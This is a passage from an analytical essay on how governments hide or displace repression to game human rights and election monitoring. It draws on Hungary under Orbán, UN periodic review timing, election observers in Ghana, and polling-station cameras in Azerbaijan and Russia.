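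Titova and colleagues propose estimating hidden repression from opinion surveys. In their model, a regime is readier to repress activists openly if the public would dislike what they want, so news of repression makes people think worse of the activists. Let *q* be the probability that people give, before any such news, to the activists' success being good for them, and *q′* the probability they give afterwards. *R* is the probability that the regime openly represses activists who organise. Then:

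Total repression = 1 − R × (q − q′)/(1 − q)

If *q* is 0.6, *q′* is 0.4 and *R* is 0.3, total repression is 0.85, of which 0.55 is hidden. Titova and colleagues applied the approach to Russia from 2020 to 2025 and found that open repression rose, in line with Freedom House and V-Dem scores. Total repression stayed close to its maximum throughout, which suggests that the regime hid more of it in the earlier years.

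The formula also gives a result near the maximum whenever opinions barely move. If *q* is 0.5 and *q′* is 0.45, total repression cannot be lower than 0.9, however much of it is visible. Opinions may appear not to move because people are afraid to answer a survey honestly. A high estimate is a good reason to search for hidden repression, but it depends too much on the model to go into a scorecard.

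### Whether outside pressure causes the switch

Governments clearly use forms of coercion that are not counted, and the usual records understate them. Establishing that outside pressure leads governments to adopt these methods is harder. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) compared 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. One score, from 0 to 8, covered killings, torture, political imprisonment and disappearances. Another, from 0 to 6, covered violations of political rights, such as abuses of the electoral process. The paper related both scores to criticism in the previous year from Amnesty International, the Western news magazines *The Economist* and *Newsweek*, and the UN Commission on Human Rights.

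More violence often followed criticism. For each additional source of criticism, the torture score rose by 0.047 and the disappearance score by 0.029, both on scales from 0 to 2. Criticism from all three sources was therefore associated with small increases of about 0.14 in the torture score and 0.09 in the disappearance score. Violations of political rights tended to fall, but the fall was not statistically significant in the main estimates.

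Hafner-Burton suggested that some governments use violence to offset political reforms they make under pressure. In Nigeria in the 1990s, General Sani Abacha's government held local elections, partly in response to foreign criticism, while terrorising citizens to keep them from the polls. But violence also broke out under Olusegun Obasanjo, an elected president who took office in 1999 and made real political improvements. Ethnic and local fighting killed almost 1,000 people within a few months, largely because the state could not control it. Hafner-Burton acknowledged that the statistics could not distinguish violence that governments used strategically from violence they were too weak to stop, and that some governments might have used even more violence if nobody had criticised them.

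Franklin's *Shame on You* (2008) reported a more hopeful result. It examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995 and found that criticism led governments to repress later challenges less.

Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020), in *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, asked what it would take to prove that one abuse had replaced another. Separate findings that pressure is associated with better political rights and with more violence are not enough, because the two changes may have happened in different countries. Critics also tend to single out governments whose abuses are already getting worse, in which case the violence would have risen anyway. A ruler may also respond to the criticism with violence without having improved anything. Substitution requires that the improvement in the targeted right lead to the new abuse.

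They repeated Hafner-Burton's analysis for 1984 to 2001, the period in which both scores were available, and filled in missing population figures. Political rights did not improve by a statistically significant amount, so there was no clear improvement for violence to offset. The rise in violence was statistically significant when they accounted for its level in one previous year, but not when they accounted for the three previous years, as Hafner-Burton had done.

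A 2013 study by Yonatan Lupu gave Strezhnev and colleagues more to work with. It concerned the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty in this field. In their version of the analysis, countries that had ratified it scored 0.06 higher on freedom of association and 0.05 lower on disappearances, on scales from 0 to 2 where higher is better. Their approach amounts to asking how much of the second change came about through the first:

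−0.05 = d + 0.06 × g

Here *d* is the treaty's direct effect on the disappearance score, and *g* is how much that score changes when freedom of association improves by one point. If the treaty had no direct effect, *g* is about −0.83, which looks like substitution. If the treaty directly lowered the disappearance score by 0.05, perhaps because joining it provoked a backlash, *g* is zero and no substitution took place.

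Strezhnev and colleagues could not estimate *d* from the data, so they tried a range of values. Even with *d* at zero, the estimate of *g* was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It became statistically significant only when they assumed that the treaty directly improved the disappearance score by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is more than its effect on freedom of association measured in the same way. Lupu's theory predicts a larger effect on freedom of association, because courts can enforce that freedom more easily than they can prove who took a missing person.

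Their criticism of the evidence is convincing, but it does not show that governments never make this switch. They acknowledge that their method gives up some precision, and it could easily miss a moderate-sized switch. Abouharb and Payne's finding on killings and disappearances involved the same treaty and has the advantage of concerning the switch itself. But governments choose whether to join a treaty, and those that join may differ in other ways.

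Random assignment avoids this problem. In a field experiment in Ghana that Strezhnev and colleagues mention, Ichino and Schündeln found that the presence of domestic observers shifted excess voter registration to areas without observers. Criticism and treaty membership aren't randomly assigned, although the UN did draw lots to set the order of its first periodic human rights reviews.

### How strong the evidence is for each substitution

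The evidence is strongest for the switch to torture that leaves no marks. Officials have stated the motive, the early history fits changes in the courts' attitude to confessions, and the comparison between countries also supports it. Strezhnev and colleagues accept that this substitution happens, but they read Rejali as arguing that monitoring was ineffective rather than that it did more harm than good.

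There is also fairly good evidence that governments disguise political charges as ordinary ones. If prosecutors could have charged someone with a political offence but chose tax evasion, the choice suggests that they wanted a different label. But they may have wanted it for voters at home rather than for a foreign indicator.

The evidence is weaker for disappearances. The treaty data do not establish that governments use them in place of abuses that are counted, so a claim about a particular country needs evidence from that country, such as police orders or testimony from officials. The cases above show that governments can use travel bans, licensing and slowed internet access to coerce people, but not that they used these measures in place of others. Strezhnev and colleagues note that repressive governments tend to behave badly in several areas at once, as Russia did when it used both slowdowns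 and shutdowns. The idea that governments generally offset better political rights with more violence has the least support, because its first step did not hold up when Strezhnev and colleagues repeated the analysis.

Monitors can justify a warning that a score is too generous by showing that arrests fell while the authorities did much the same damage to the same people by other means. To blame the indicator for a wave of tax cases, they would also have to show that it reduced arrests and that the fall in arrests led to the tax cases. Both links were assumed in the earlier example of a ruler with two methods.

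Monitors can often meet that lower standard with names and case files. They can list the people the state arrested before the count began to affect aid, then follow them for several years through tax courts, licensing registers, border refusals and missing-person reports. They should also follow similar people who never criticised the government. If tax cases rise equally in both groups, the likelier explanation is a general campaign against tax evasion.

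## Checking for suppression built from individually lawful measures

A government can also restrict freedom through laws that each look acceptable on their own. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president dissolve parliament, provided that an election followed within 60 days. It also let the president declare a state of emergency, which parliament could end. Many constitutions contain both powers. In February 1933 President Hindenburg, on the advice of his chancellor, Adolf Hitler, dissolved parliament and then declared an emergency before the election, when no parliament was sitting to end it.

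Kim Lane Scheppele, a professor of sociology and international affairs at Princeton, uses this example in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* to show why checklists fail. A reviewer using a checklist of good rules would have approved both articles. In *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013), she named the general problem after the monster in Mary Shelley's novel. A Frankenstate combines parts taken from healthy democracies, and the harm comes from how those parts interact.

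A government can usually find a respected democracy that has the rule it wants, so critics who object to the rule seem to be applying a double standard. Reviewers also tend to specialise. When Hungary rebuilt its legal system after 2010, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, sent separate teams to assess the media law, the courts, the election law and several others. One team followed the constitution and its amendments throughout, but according to Scheppele no team could take account of everything that was changing. The teams could therefore assess their own laws correctly and still miss the laws' combined effect.

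Governments that stay within the law seem to attract less criticism. Poland's government, elected in 2015, refused to publish rulings of the constitutional court that went against it, and the European Commission began a formal procedure within months. The Commission had criticized Hungary's government much less, which had enough votes to amend the constitution instead of breaking it. The Commission may also have acted faster on Poland because it had already watched Hungary for five years.

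### How Hungary's election rules worked together

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in parliament, more than the two thirds needed to amend the constitution. Scheppele's *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022) describes how the government then changed the election law.

Hungary's government halved the size of parliament, which many people welcomed because the old one was unwieldy and expensive. This required redrawing every district, which the government did behind closed doors. The new districts ranged from about 60,000 to 90,000 voters, with the larger ones in opposition strongholds. Germany also tolerates large differences between districts, but it uses seats filled from party lists to bring each party's total back into line with its share of the vote. Hungary adopted Germany's tolerance for unequal districts without this correction.

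The government also abolished the second round of voting in the districts. Hungary had one large party on the right and several smaller ones opposing it, so Fidesz could now win a district with well under half the vote. The Bulwark's *Expect a Viktor Orbán Win Next Month* noted that a single round might have produced a two-party democracy like Britain's if the parties had competed on equal terms.

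Other rules made it harder for the opposition to unite. A single party needed 5 percent of the national vote to win list seats, an alliance of two needed 10 percent, and a larger alliance needed 15. A party that wanted its own national list also had to run candidates in at least 27 districts, where it would compete with its natural allies. In 2014 one centre-left party stayed out of the opposition alliance, and Fidesz won 91 percent of the districts with 45 percent of the vote.

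Two further changes affected the list seats. Countries that combine districts with party lists often add the votes of losing district candidates to their parties' list totals. Hungary began adding the winner's surplus too, a practice it took from Italy. If one candidate beats another 400 votes to 200, the loser's party receives 200 extra list votes. The winner needed only 201 votes, so the winner's party receives the other 199. The government also offered citizenship and a vote to ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, and 95 percent of those who voted from there in 2014 chose Fidesz.

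Scheppele estimates that in 2014 the rule on surplus votes gave Fidesz six seats and the rule on voters abroad gave it 1.4. Those are 3 percent and 0.7 percent of a parliament of 199, so a reviewer looking for large effects might have approved both rules. But Fidesz won exactly the 133 seats it needed for a two-thirds majority, and would have fallen short if either rule had been missing. The majority let it change the rules again whenever the opposition adapted. In 2020 it raised the number of districts a party must contest to run a national list from 27 to 71, and in 2021 it allowed people to register in districts where they did not live.

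These estimates hold the votes fixed, but parties would have campaigned differently under other rules. Orbán was also popular. In 2022 Fidesz beat the united opposition by 20 points in the party-list vote, and Scheppele accepts that he would have been hard to beat even in a fair election.

Reviewers can still test the rules as a package by applying them to real or hypothetical results. Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, did this in April 2012, two years before the first election under the new law. It found that if Fidesz and the left won equal numbers of votes, Fidesz would finish ten seats ahead. It also found that Fidesz would have won the 2006 election, which it lost under the old rules.

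### Ordinary laws applied selectively

*Stealth Authoritarianism*, by the legal scholar Ozan Varol, describes how rulers who cannot risk open repression protect their power with the same kinds of law that exist in reputable democracies. The same libel law or tax code can have very different effects in two countries, depending on whom the authorities use it against. Comparing the texts would not reveal this difference, so monitors have to compare how the authorities treat critics with how they treat everyone else.

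Hungary's government combined measures against the press and applied them selectively. In 2010 it withdrew state advertising from critical news outlets and threatened to cancel contracts with private companies that continued to advertise in them. The next year it set up a media council, controlled by Fidesz, that could impose ruinous fines. Friends of Orbán bought many of the weakened outlets cheaply, and the state advertising came back. After the 2018 election, loyal owners gave more than 500 outlets to one foundation.

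Democracies also have governments that buy advertising, regulators that fine broadcasters, and rich people who buy newspapers. Hungary's government had little need to jail journalists or censor them openly. In the 2022 campaign, public television gave the opposition's leader five minutes on a Wednesday morning to present his programme.

### How small cuts add up

Suppose a reviewer passes any measure that cuts independent media's reach by less than 5 percent. A government then introduces 30 measures, each of which cuts the remaining reach by 3 percent. All 30 pass, and the reach left at the end is:

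0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40

The independent outlets have lost 60 percent of their audience, although no single measure failed the test. A cumulative baseline reveals this loss by comparing current reach with reach in a fixed earlier year. If each measure cuts reach by 3 percent and the reviewer investigates any total fall of more than 10 percent, the fourth measure triggers an investigation, because 0.97⁴ is about 0.885, a fall of 11.5 percent. Freedom House risks missing similar gradual declines because it starts from last year's scores.

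However, a cumulative baseline produces more false alarms. Suppose no government interferes with the media, and reach rises or falls at random, with a standard deviation of 3 points a year. A country would then lose more than 10 points in a single year only about once in 2,300 years. But random changes accumulate, so after *n* years their standard deviation is 3 × √n points, or about 9.5 after ten years. By then, roughly 15 percent of these countries would be more than 10 points below the baseline.

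A general decline causes even more trouble. If independent outlets lose 2 percent of their reach every year because readers move to social media, every country breaches the 10 percent limit in the sixth year. Hungary's critical outlets began to fail while news companies worldwide were struggling, which Scheppele notes made it hard for outsiders to see that the causes were different. Comparing critical outlets with pro-government ones in the same country would remove much of the shared decline. A breach should prompt a closer look at the whole system rather than an automatic cut in the score.

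The result also depends on the baseline year. A reviewer who picks an unusually free year will find decline almost everywhere, while one who picks a year after most of the damage was done will find little. Publishing the year and the limit in advance at least prevents the reviewer from choosing them to suit the result.

Even a good cumulative baseline misses rules that have not yet had any effect. Hungary's constitution created a three-member budget council that can veto any budget that adds to the national debt, as almost any budget would. It also lets the president dissolve parliament if there is no budget by 31 March. Fidesz appointed the council's members to long terms, and its parliamentary majority chose the president. If Fidesz lost an election, its appointees could bring down the new government every spring until voters elected a parliament that Fidesz liked. Scheppele acknowledges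 that the government may have created this trap by accident. While Fidesz was in power, the trap had no effect on anyone's freedom that an indicator could have recorded.

She proposes asking whether a democracy is self-sustaining, meaning whether the next electorate will be able to make its own choices. A reviewer could apply this question by assuming that the opposition wins 55 percent of the seats, then listing everyone who could block its budget, laws and appointments.

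### When the ratings changed

Scheppele said in Democracy Paradox's *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary's Narrow Path Back to Democracy* that Orbán's government entrenched itself mostly in its first three years. Hungary fell to a lower category in the main international ratings only later.

| Year | Change in Hungary | Change of category |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz wins two thirds of the seats and starts amending the constitution | |
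| 2011 | New constitution, election law and media council | |
| 2013 | Fourth amendment bars the Constitutional Court from reviewing the substance of amendments | |
| 2014 | First election under the new rules | |
| 2015 | | Freedom House's *Nations in Transit* no longer rates Hungary a fully consolidated democracy |
| 2018 | Owners give more than 500 media outlets to one foundation | |
| 2019 | | *Freedom in the World* moves Hungary from Free to Partly Free; Hungary crosses into "electoral autocracy" |

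*Nations in Transit* is Freedom House's separate survey of formerly communist countries. The Lowy Institute's *Anti-democratic actors consolidate power* gives the date for "electoral autocracy", a V-Dem category for countries whose multiparty elections fall short of democratic standards.

Freedom House was therefore the first to change a category, though only after the main laws were in force and Fidesz had won an election under them. This does not show whether its scores or V-Dem's fell first, because a score can decline for years before a country crosses into a lower category. Comparing the scores requires the editions published at the time, because V-Dem re-estimates past years with each release, and a fall that appears in today's data may not have been visible then.

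Some of the delay is defensible, because these ratings describe how free people are now, and in 2012 nobody had yet voted under the new election law. But anyone who wanted a warning would have learned more from Political Capital's simulation than from Hungary's rating.

### Whether Orbán's defeat disproves the ratings

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53 percent of the vote and 71 percent of the seats, and Orbán conceded. Kedhi's *On Autocracy, Hungary, and the Cost of Crying Wolf* (2026) argued that a supposed autocrat had "lost a free election and left". The European Conservative's *Orbán Defeat Dismantles Brussels' False Narrative About Hungary* (2026) made a similar case against those who had said the opposition could never win. Spiked's *No, Viktor Orbán Was Not an 'Autocrat'* (2026) argued that Orbán's quick concession showed he had meant the word "democracy" in his phrase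 "illiberal democracy".

The objection does count against the strongest predictions. In 2022 Scheppele wrote that Orbán could remain in power "indefinitely" as long as he controlled the election rules, but he lost the 2026 election while still controlling them.

The ratings amount to a weaker claim, because an incumbent can lose an unfair election. If unfair conditions had given Orbán an 80 percent chance of winning each of the four elections from 2014 to 2026, he would still have had a 59 percent chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.8⁴).

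In *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (2026), Scheppele attributes the result to the electoral rules, which gave rural votes extra weight and gave any party that swept the countryside a much larger share of seats than of votes. Magyar had belonged to Fidesz for twenty years and understood this. He spent most of two years campaigning outside the cities, sometimes in six or eight villages a day, and his party won more than 90 of the 106 districts. Lawfare noted that Orbán had designed the advantage for the largest party on the assumption that his opponents would stay divided, but this time the smaller parties stood aside.

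Some of what critics called rigging therefore helped whichever party was ahead. The law before Orbán's reforms had done the same, giving Fidesz 68 percent of the seats for 53 percent of the vote in 2010. In Political Capital's simulation, the part that favoured only Fidesz was worth ten seats when the vote was tied. That is a serious advantage, but a challenger with a clear lead can overcome it, so the law shut out challengers less than its boldest critics believed.

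The result is much weaker evidence about whether the campaign was fair. Magyar had no airtime on the media that Orbán controlled, and state security services infiltrated his campaign. *The Lesson of Hungary's Vote* (Roznai, 2026) attributes the change of government to exceptional conditions, not fair ones. *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (Végh, 2026) concludes that electoral autocracies are more vulnerable than they look, but that this defeat needed a unifying challenger, mass mobilisation, a weak economy and a government that could not risk harsher repression, partly because Hungary depends on foreign investment. Few opposition parties can count on having all four conditions.

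### What the new government inherited

Winning the election did not give Magyar control of the state. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) lists the appointees who remained in office. The Constitutional Court had 15 judges chosen under Orbán, and only five of their terms would end within four years. Its president's term ran until 2037, and the head of the media regulator could stay until 2030. The budget trap was also still in place, and the council members' terms ended in 2029, 2031 and 2034. In *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, Scheppele told Gultasli that Orbán had also made almost 50 laws, some on matters such as social welfare, impossible to change with an ordinary majority.

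Magyar's party held 71 percent of the seats, so it could amend the constitution alone. With 55 percent, it could have formed a government but would have needed votes from other parties to change any of these measures. That requirement is the best evidence that the system was less free than the change of government suggests. An indicator based only on whether the opposition can win would not have captured it.

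By July 2026 the new majority in parliament had passed an amendment to remove the country's president and four constitutional judges by lowering the retirement age with immediate effect. Human Rights Watch objected. Scheppele acknowledged in the Democracy Paradox interview that the amendment breached the rule of law, but defended it, arguing that governments that leave such appointees in place tend to fail and the autocrats then return.

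A cumulative baseline applied evenly would rightly flag the new government's measures too. The reviewer can then ask whether those measures make the government easier or harder to replace. Parliament has limited prime ministers to a total of eight years in office, which binds Magyar as well as Orbán, and has reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority. Both changes make the government easier to replace. The election law that turned 53 percent of the vote into 71 percent of the seats now favours Tisza, and Scheppele told Gultasli that the party should replace it with a proportional system while it still has the votes.

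## Checking for reforms staged for the monitor

A government can choose the day of a prisoner release, and the release makes news at once, whereas Hungary's new laws took years to lower its ratings. At a UN review of Israel's human rights record in Geneva on 29 October 2013, the Israeli delegation announced that Israel would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. Egypt, Pakistan and several other states commended the announcement and called for more releases.

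The review may not have prompted the release. The United States had helped to broker an earlier one, and the delegation presented both releases as steps towards an agreement with the Palestinians. Single cases usually leave this doubt, because governments free prisoners for many reasons. It is easier to tell whether reviews lead to releases when the review dates are unrelated to events in the country, and the UN set most of these dates by drawing lots.

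### The lottery behind the UN's reviews

The Universal Periodic Review, which the UN created in 2006, examines the human rights record of every member state. A government reports on its own record, UN bodies and outside groups supply other reports, and delegates from other countries then question the government's representatives for three and a half hours. In the first two rounds, the delegates made about 150 recommendations per review. The reports are due at least five months before the questioning, so every government has time to prepare.

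The UN Human Rights Council held the lottery on 21 September 2007. The lottery spread each region's countries over 12 sessions between April 2008 and October 2011, and later rounds kept the same order. Some dates were not random. A rule tied the first reviews of 56 countries to the end of their terms on the Council, Switzerland and Colombia volunteered, and Haiti's review moved to the end of the first round after the country's 2010 earthquake.

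Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, used these dates to study UN members from 2008 to 2020. Each observation is one country in one year, and about 470 of the roughly 2,270 observations included a review. In words, the model is:

Outcome = country's usual level + worldwide level that year + τ × Review + controls

*Review* is 1 in a year when the country came up for review and 0 otherwise, so τ is the change a review brings about. The controls include population, income and how democratic the country is.

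Because a lottery set the review dates, τ can be treated as an effect and not just an association. A country that drew 2010 instead of 2011 did not get the earlier date by behaving worse, whereas in Hafner-Burton's data critics chose which governments to single out. Reviewed and unreviewed countries were also very similar. The largest gap among the characteristics Schmidt compared was in population, at 0.088 of a standard deviation.

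| Event in a given year | Without a review | With a review |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty for opposition figures | 2.43% | 4.44% |
| Prosecutions of officials for human rights abuses begin, after a year with none | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| New truth commission | 1.55% | 0.21% |

Governments under review were also less likely to grant their own officials amnesty for past abuses. Measured respect for human rights did not change, whether Schmidt used a general index or V-Dem's scores for torture and political killings. Schmidt's explanation is that leaders can issue an amnesty quickly but have much less control over police and prison guards. Some abuses also come from poor training or overloaded courts, which a review does nothing to fix in the short run.

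These events are rare, so the effects are small in absolute terms. The difference in amnesties amounts to about nine extra over 470 review years. The result for truth commissions is based on 29 commissions, one in a review year and 28 in other years. If the timing had been random, about six would have fallen in review years, and the chance of one or none would have been roughly 1 in 100.

Schmidt also simulated the lottery 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such results. The finding on amnesties held up even when the 56 Council members kept their actual dates. The findings on prosecutions and truth commissions were less secure under that stricter test.

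Schmidt argues that governments under scrutiny avoid creating truth commissions, which investigate past abuses, because a commission may uncover new evidence. They would also get little credit for creating one. In the first two rounds, delegates' comments mentioned a truth commission six times and used words such as "prosecute" and "prosecution" 1,373 times. A lack of credit would explain why reviews do not encourage commissions, but not why commissions become rarer. Governments might also postpone them until the review is over. Schmidt found no rise in commissions in the years after a review, but there are so few that a small rise would be easy to miss.

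### Why a timed release can still be a real one

A prisoner released because a review is coming is as free as one released for any other reason, so timing a release for a review does not by itself make it gaming. Schmidt also cites research showing that symbolic concessions can constrain a government later, because publicly reversing them damages its reputation.

Raters go wrong when they infer too much from a release. Suppose a government holds 200 political prisoners and frees 20 before a review. It is accurate to lower the count to 180. But a rater who also raises the score for free expression, reasoning that critics are now safer, needs evidence that the police have stopped arresting people for the same kinds of criticism. Schmidt's results give no reason to assume that they have.

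Amnesties increased mainly in countries where courts place few limits on the executive. A leader there can free opponents at short notice, and can often jail them again just as easily. Schmidt counted amnesties rather than the people they covered, and did not test whether governments later went back on the amnesties. Some of those people may never have been in prison, as with the amnesty Pakistan issued for rebels in Balochistan before its 2012 review.

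The extra amnesties appeared only in the review year, with no clear change in the three years on either side. If governments had brought forward amnesties they were already planning, the next few years should have had fewer. Schmidt found no such drop, though one spread over several years would be hard to detect. He concludes that there is not enough evidence to tell whether the reforms were for show.

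Monitors should give promises less credit than releases. A state under review says which recommendations it accepts, and Debre and Sommerer (2024) found in *Autocratization and international preferences towards the Liberal International Order* that governments moving away from democracy were generally more likely than stable ones to accept recommendations. The exception was countries that were still democracies, which accepted fewer while their democracy was in decline. Accepting a recommendation requires little of a government at the time, so monitors should check what it did about the ones it accepted in the previous round.

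### Women's rights and foreign approval

An autocrat can bring more women into parliament without giving the opposition a chance of winning. The political scientists Sarah Bush and Pär Zetterberg ran survey experiments in the United States and Sweden to test how foreigners respond to this. People who read about an undemocratic country tended to judge it more democratic, and to be more willing to send it aid, if more women sat in its parliament. In later work with Daniela Donno, they reported that reforms to women's rights also earned autocracies approval abroad. Debre and Sommerer cite research by Donno and colleagues finding that this strategy was most evident in regimes between democracy and full autocracy.

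The experiments show that autocrats have an incentive to make such reforms, but not that any particular government acted on it. A law that lets women inherit land improves their lives even if the ruler passed it to please donors. Raters should give credit for it under women's rights without changing the scores for elections and the press. Freedom House seems to do this for Rwanda, which it rates Not Free even though women hold more than 60 percent of the seats in the lower house.

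### Observers and the places they do not visit

A government can time its good behavior to a periodic review, and a party can behave well where election observers are present and cheat elsewhere. *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (Ichino and Schündeln) measured this shift to unobserved places during Ghana's 2008 voter registration. A party that wants its supporters to vote twice first needs extra names on the register, or turnout will look suspiciously high. The electoral commission expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million. Some were people who had lost their cards and registered again by mistake, but the excess was far larger than the margin in the presidential election that followed, which was under 50,000 votes.

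Ichino and Schündeln assigned observers at random in two stages. They grouped constituencies in threes by previous election results, then sent observers to one in each group and left the other two as controls, which gave 13 constituencies with observers and 26 without. Within the 13, they sent observers to about a quarter of the local areas.

They needed the untouched constituencies because comparing neighbouring registration centres can mislead. Suppose two centres would each have added 100 false names. An observer at one prevents 40 of them, but 20 of those are registered at the other centre instead. The observed centre now has 60 false names and its neighbour has 120. The gap between them is 60, but the observer has reduced the total by only 20.

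Between 2004 and 2008 the number of registered voters grew by about 26 percent in the average area. Within constituencies that had observers, growth was 3.5 percentage points lower in areas assigned an observer than in the others. An area's growth was 2.7 points higher for each observed area within five kilometres, as one would expect if parties drove their supporters to the next centre. Apart from these effects, growth was 4.1 points lower in constituencies with observers than in control constituencies, though this estimate is less certain. Registration in an unobserved area with one observed neighbour still grew by 1.4 points less than in the control constituencies (−4.1 + 2.7). Ichino and Schündeln estimated that observers reduced registrations by about 4,600 overall in the 13 constituencies, so observers displaced only some of the irregularities.

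Another experiment placed observers at 30, 50 or 80 percent of the polling stations in randomly chosen constituencies during Ghana's 2012 elections. Hanson's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana* reports that fraud was about 60 percent less likely at observed stations. Even in heavily observed constituencies, cases of more people voting than had registered rose by only 13 percent at the unobserved stations.

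That average combines very different results from different places. Parties moved a great deal of fraud to unobserved stations in their own strongholds, while in competitive constituencies fraud fell at unobserved stations too. However, *Electoral fraud or violence*, an article on the same elections, reports that party activists in competitive areas moved violence to the stations without observers, which a monitor looking only for fraud would have missed.

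Governments may also respond to observers by putting more pressure on voters. The Monkey Cage (2012) described research in which randomly assigned local observers lowered reported turnout by 1 to 3 percentage points, a sign of less ballot stuffing. The abstract, which Election Updates published, suggests that autocrats then turn to vote buying and intimidation.

### What polling-station cameras miss

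Azerbaijan was the first country to install webcams in individual polling stations. Sjoberg (2012) found that stations with cameras reported lower turnout, which again suggests less ballot stuffing. However, the last digits of their vote totals suggest that officials invented some of the totals. In honest counts, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about a tenth of the time, whereas people who make up numbers tend to favour some digits. The last digits fitted the even pattern at stations without cameras (p = 0.61), but departed from it at the 5 percent significance level at stations with cameras. Officials may have stopped adding ballots in front of the camera and started changing the count out of its view.

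This evidence is only suggestive. Azerbaijan did not assign the cameras at random, so Sjoberg matched stations on size, district, past turnout and competitiveness. A result that is significant in one group but not in the other also does not establish that the groups differ. Officials who add exactly 100 votes leave the last digit unchanged, so a false total can pass the test. *Azerbaijan Webcam Redux* (2010) reported that stations with cameras had both lower turnout and lower support for the government in a referendum. That fits a real reduction in fraud better than a complete switch to another kind.

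The evidence from Russia is stronger. For the 2018 presidential election, officials proposed cameras for polling stations with more than 1,000 registered voters. A station with 1,010 voters should be much like one with 990, except that it is more likely to have a camera. In *Illusive Transparency*, Faikina used data from 23,000 stations to compare those on either side of this threshold. Stations just above it recorded about 25 fewer votes for the incumbent. Faikina estimated that a camera reduced his vote by about 8.3 percent, but that more than half of the reduction reappeared as extra votes at neighbouring stations without cameras.

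The cameras also improved the government's reputation. Two weeks before the 2019 local elections, Faikina told a random half of 1,097 survey respondents that many polling stations would have video monitoring. Among people who had not heard of an earlier transparency measure, 34.5 percent of those told about the monitoring were willing to vote for the ruling party, compared with 25.8 percent of the rest. The share who fully trusted the results rose from 22.6 percent to about 29 percent. The cameras did reduce some fraud, but people could not learn from the announcement how much fraud had moved elsewhere.

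### Observers who come to approve

A government can also invite observers who will praise the election whatever happens. In *Zombies Ahead*, Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) collected data on 141 observer groups and classed a group as low-quality if it was neither willing nor able to report fraud. Low-quality groups attended about 23 percent of the elections in the dataset in 2000 and 39 percent in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality observers stayed roughly level.

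Azerbaijan's parliamentary election in February 2020 had both kinds of observer mission. The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) concluded in a 42-page report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, called the vote "competitive, open, free and consistent with the principles of democratic elections" in a ten-page report. An OSCE observer told Forbidden Stories, for *Azerbaijan’s business of election observation*, that the friendly missions mostly visited either a few polling stations or a large number in record time.

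EPDE (2024), a European network of election-monitoring groups, found that many of the observers it considered fake at Azerbaijan's 2024 election belonged to parliamentary friendship groups with the country. The recruiting has since become more organised. According to EPDE's *When Election Officials Become Fake Observers*, the organisers of a Moscow conference in April 2026 counted more than 150 participants from 60 countries.

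The presence of a friendly mission is weak evidence that a government rigged the vote. Sunn Bush and colleagues found that countries were more likely to host low-quality observers if they had close ties to Russia or belonged to regional organisations made up mostly of autocracies. But South Africa, a democracy, has also hosted such observers from its own regional organisation. The evidence is stronger if the government also excludes or obstructs observers who have criticised it before.

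Freedom House relies on reputable election observers, which gives it some protection against favorable verdicts from friendly missions. Voters may find it harder to tell which missions are reputable. *Understanding And Interrupting Authoritarian Collaboration* (Cottiero, 2024) cites a survey in which Tunisians found Arab League observers more credible than European Union observers, although researchers regard the EU's methods as more rigorous.

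*Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) found that contradictory verdicts left people less certain about misconduct and about the observers' reliability. Cottiero notes that voters are less likely to protest in such cases. A friendly mission can therefore help a government without convincing anyone that the election was fair. An indicator that treats the absence of protest as acceptance of the result will rate the election too highly.

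### Signs of staging in the record

Monitors can start by comparing the dates of a government's concessions with those of reviews, summits and aid decisions. A single well-timed prisoner release is weak evidence of staging, because Schmidt's figures imply that more than half of the amnesties in review years would have happened anyway.

A repeated pattern is more informative than a single match. Suppose a country had three reviews in 13 years and issued three amnesties, each in a different year. If the timing were random, the chance that all three amnesties fell in review years would be 1 in 286. But some of nearly 200 countries will show a match by luck, so monitors should choose which events to check before looking at the dates of the amnesties.

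Monitors should then follow each released person by name for a year or two, checking whether the police arrest the person again and whether he or she can publish, travel and stand for office. They should also follow prosecutions of officials to the end, because Schmidt's measure records only that they began. A case against a junior policeman that prosecutors drop after the review counts as much in that measure as the conviction of a general.

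New arrests can cancel out releases. If a government starts the year with 200 political prisoners, frees 60 and arrests 50 more, it ends the year with 190. News reports of the 60 releases would suggest much more progress than the net fall of ten. In September 2025 Belarus freed 52 prisoners under a deal in which the United States eased sanctions on the Belarusian state airline. Viasna, a Belarusian human rights group, still listed more than 1,000 political prisoners afterwards and went on adding names. The total alone can also mislead, because a steady number may mean either that the same people remain in prison or that new critics keep replacing those released. Monitors should therefore record arrests and releases separately.

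The people who supply a review with information deserve particular attention. In a document Schmidt cites, the US State Department raised the possibility that the 2019 arrests of LGBT activists in Equatorial Guinea were a reaction to the country's review.

Governments that stage reforms also have reason to refuse measures that would reveal more, such as a truth commission, unannounced prison visits or public access to polling-station cameras. Russia ordered webcams for its 95,000 polling stations in 2012, after the largest protests in years, at a cost of half a billion dollars. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that the authorities were restricting the public livestream before that September's parliamentary election. An independent election watchdog said the authorities wanted to stop viewers from noticing falsified votes and spreading the evidence online, as viewers had done before.

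A government may have innocent reasons for refusing, such as cost or voters' privacy. Monitors can test these by asking for something cheaper or less intrusive, such as recordings on request from polling stations with unusual turnout, or publication of every station's count. If the government refuses those as well, cost and privacy are unlikely to be the real reasons.

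## Checking for pressure on raters and their sources

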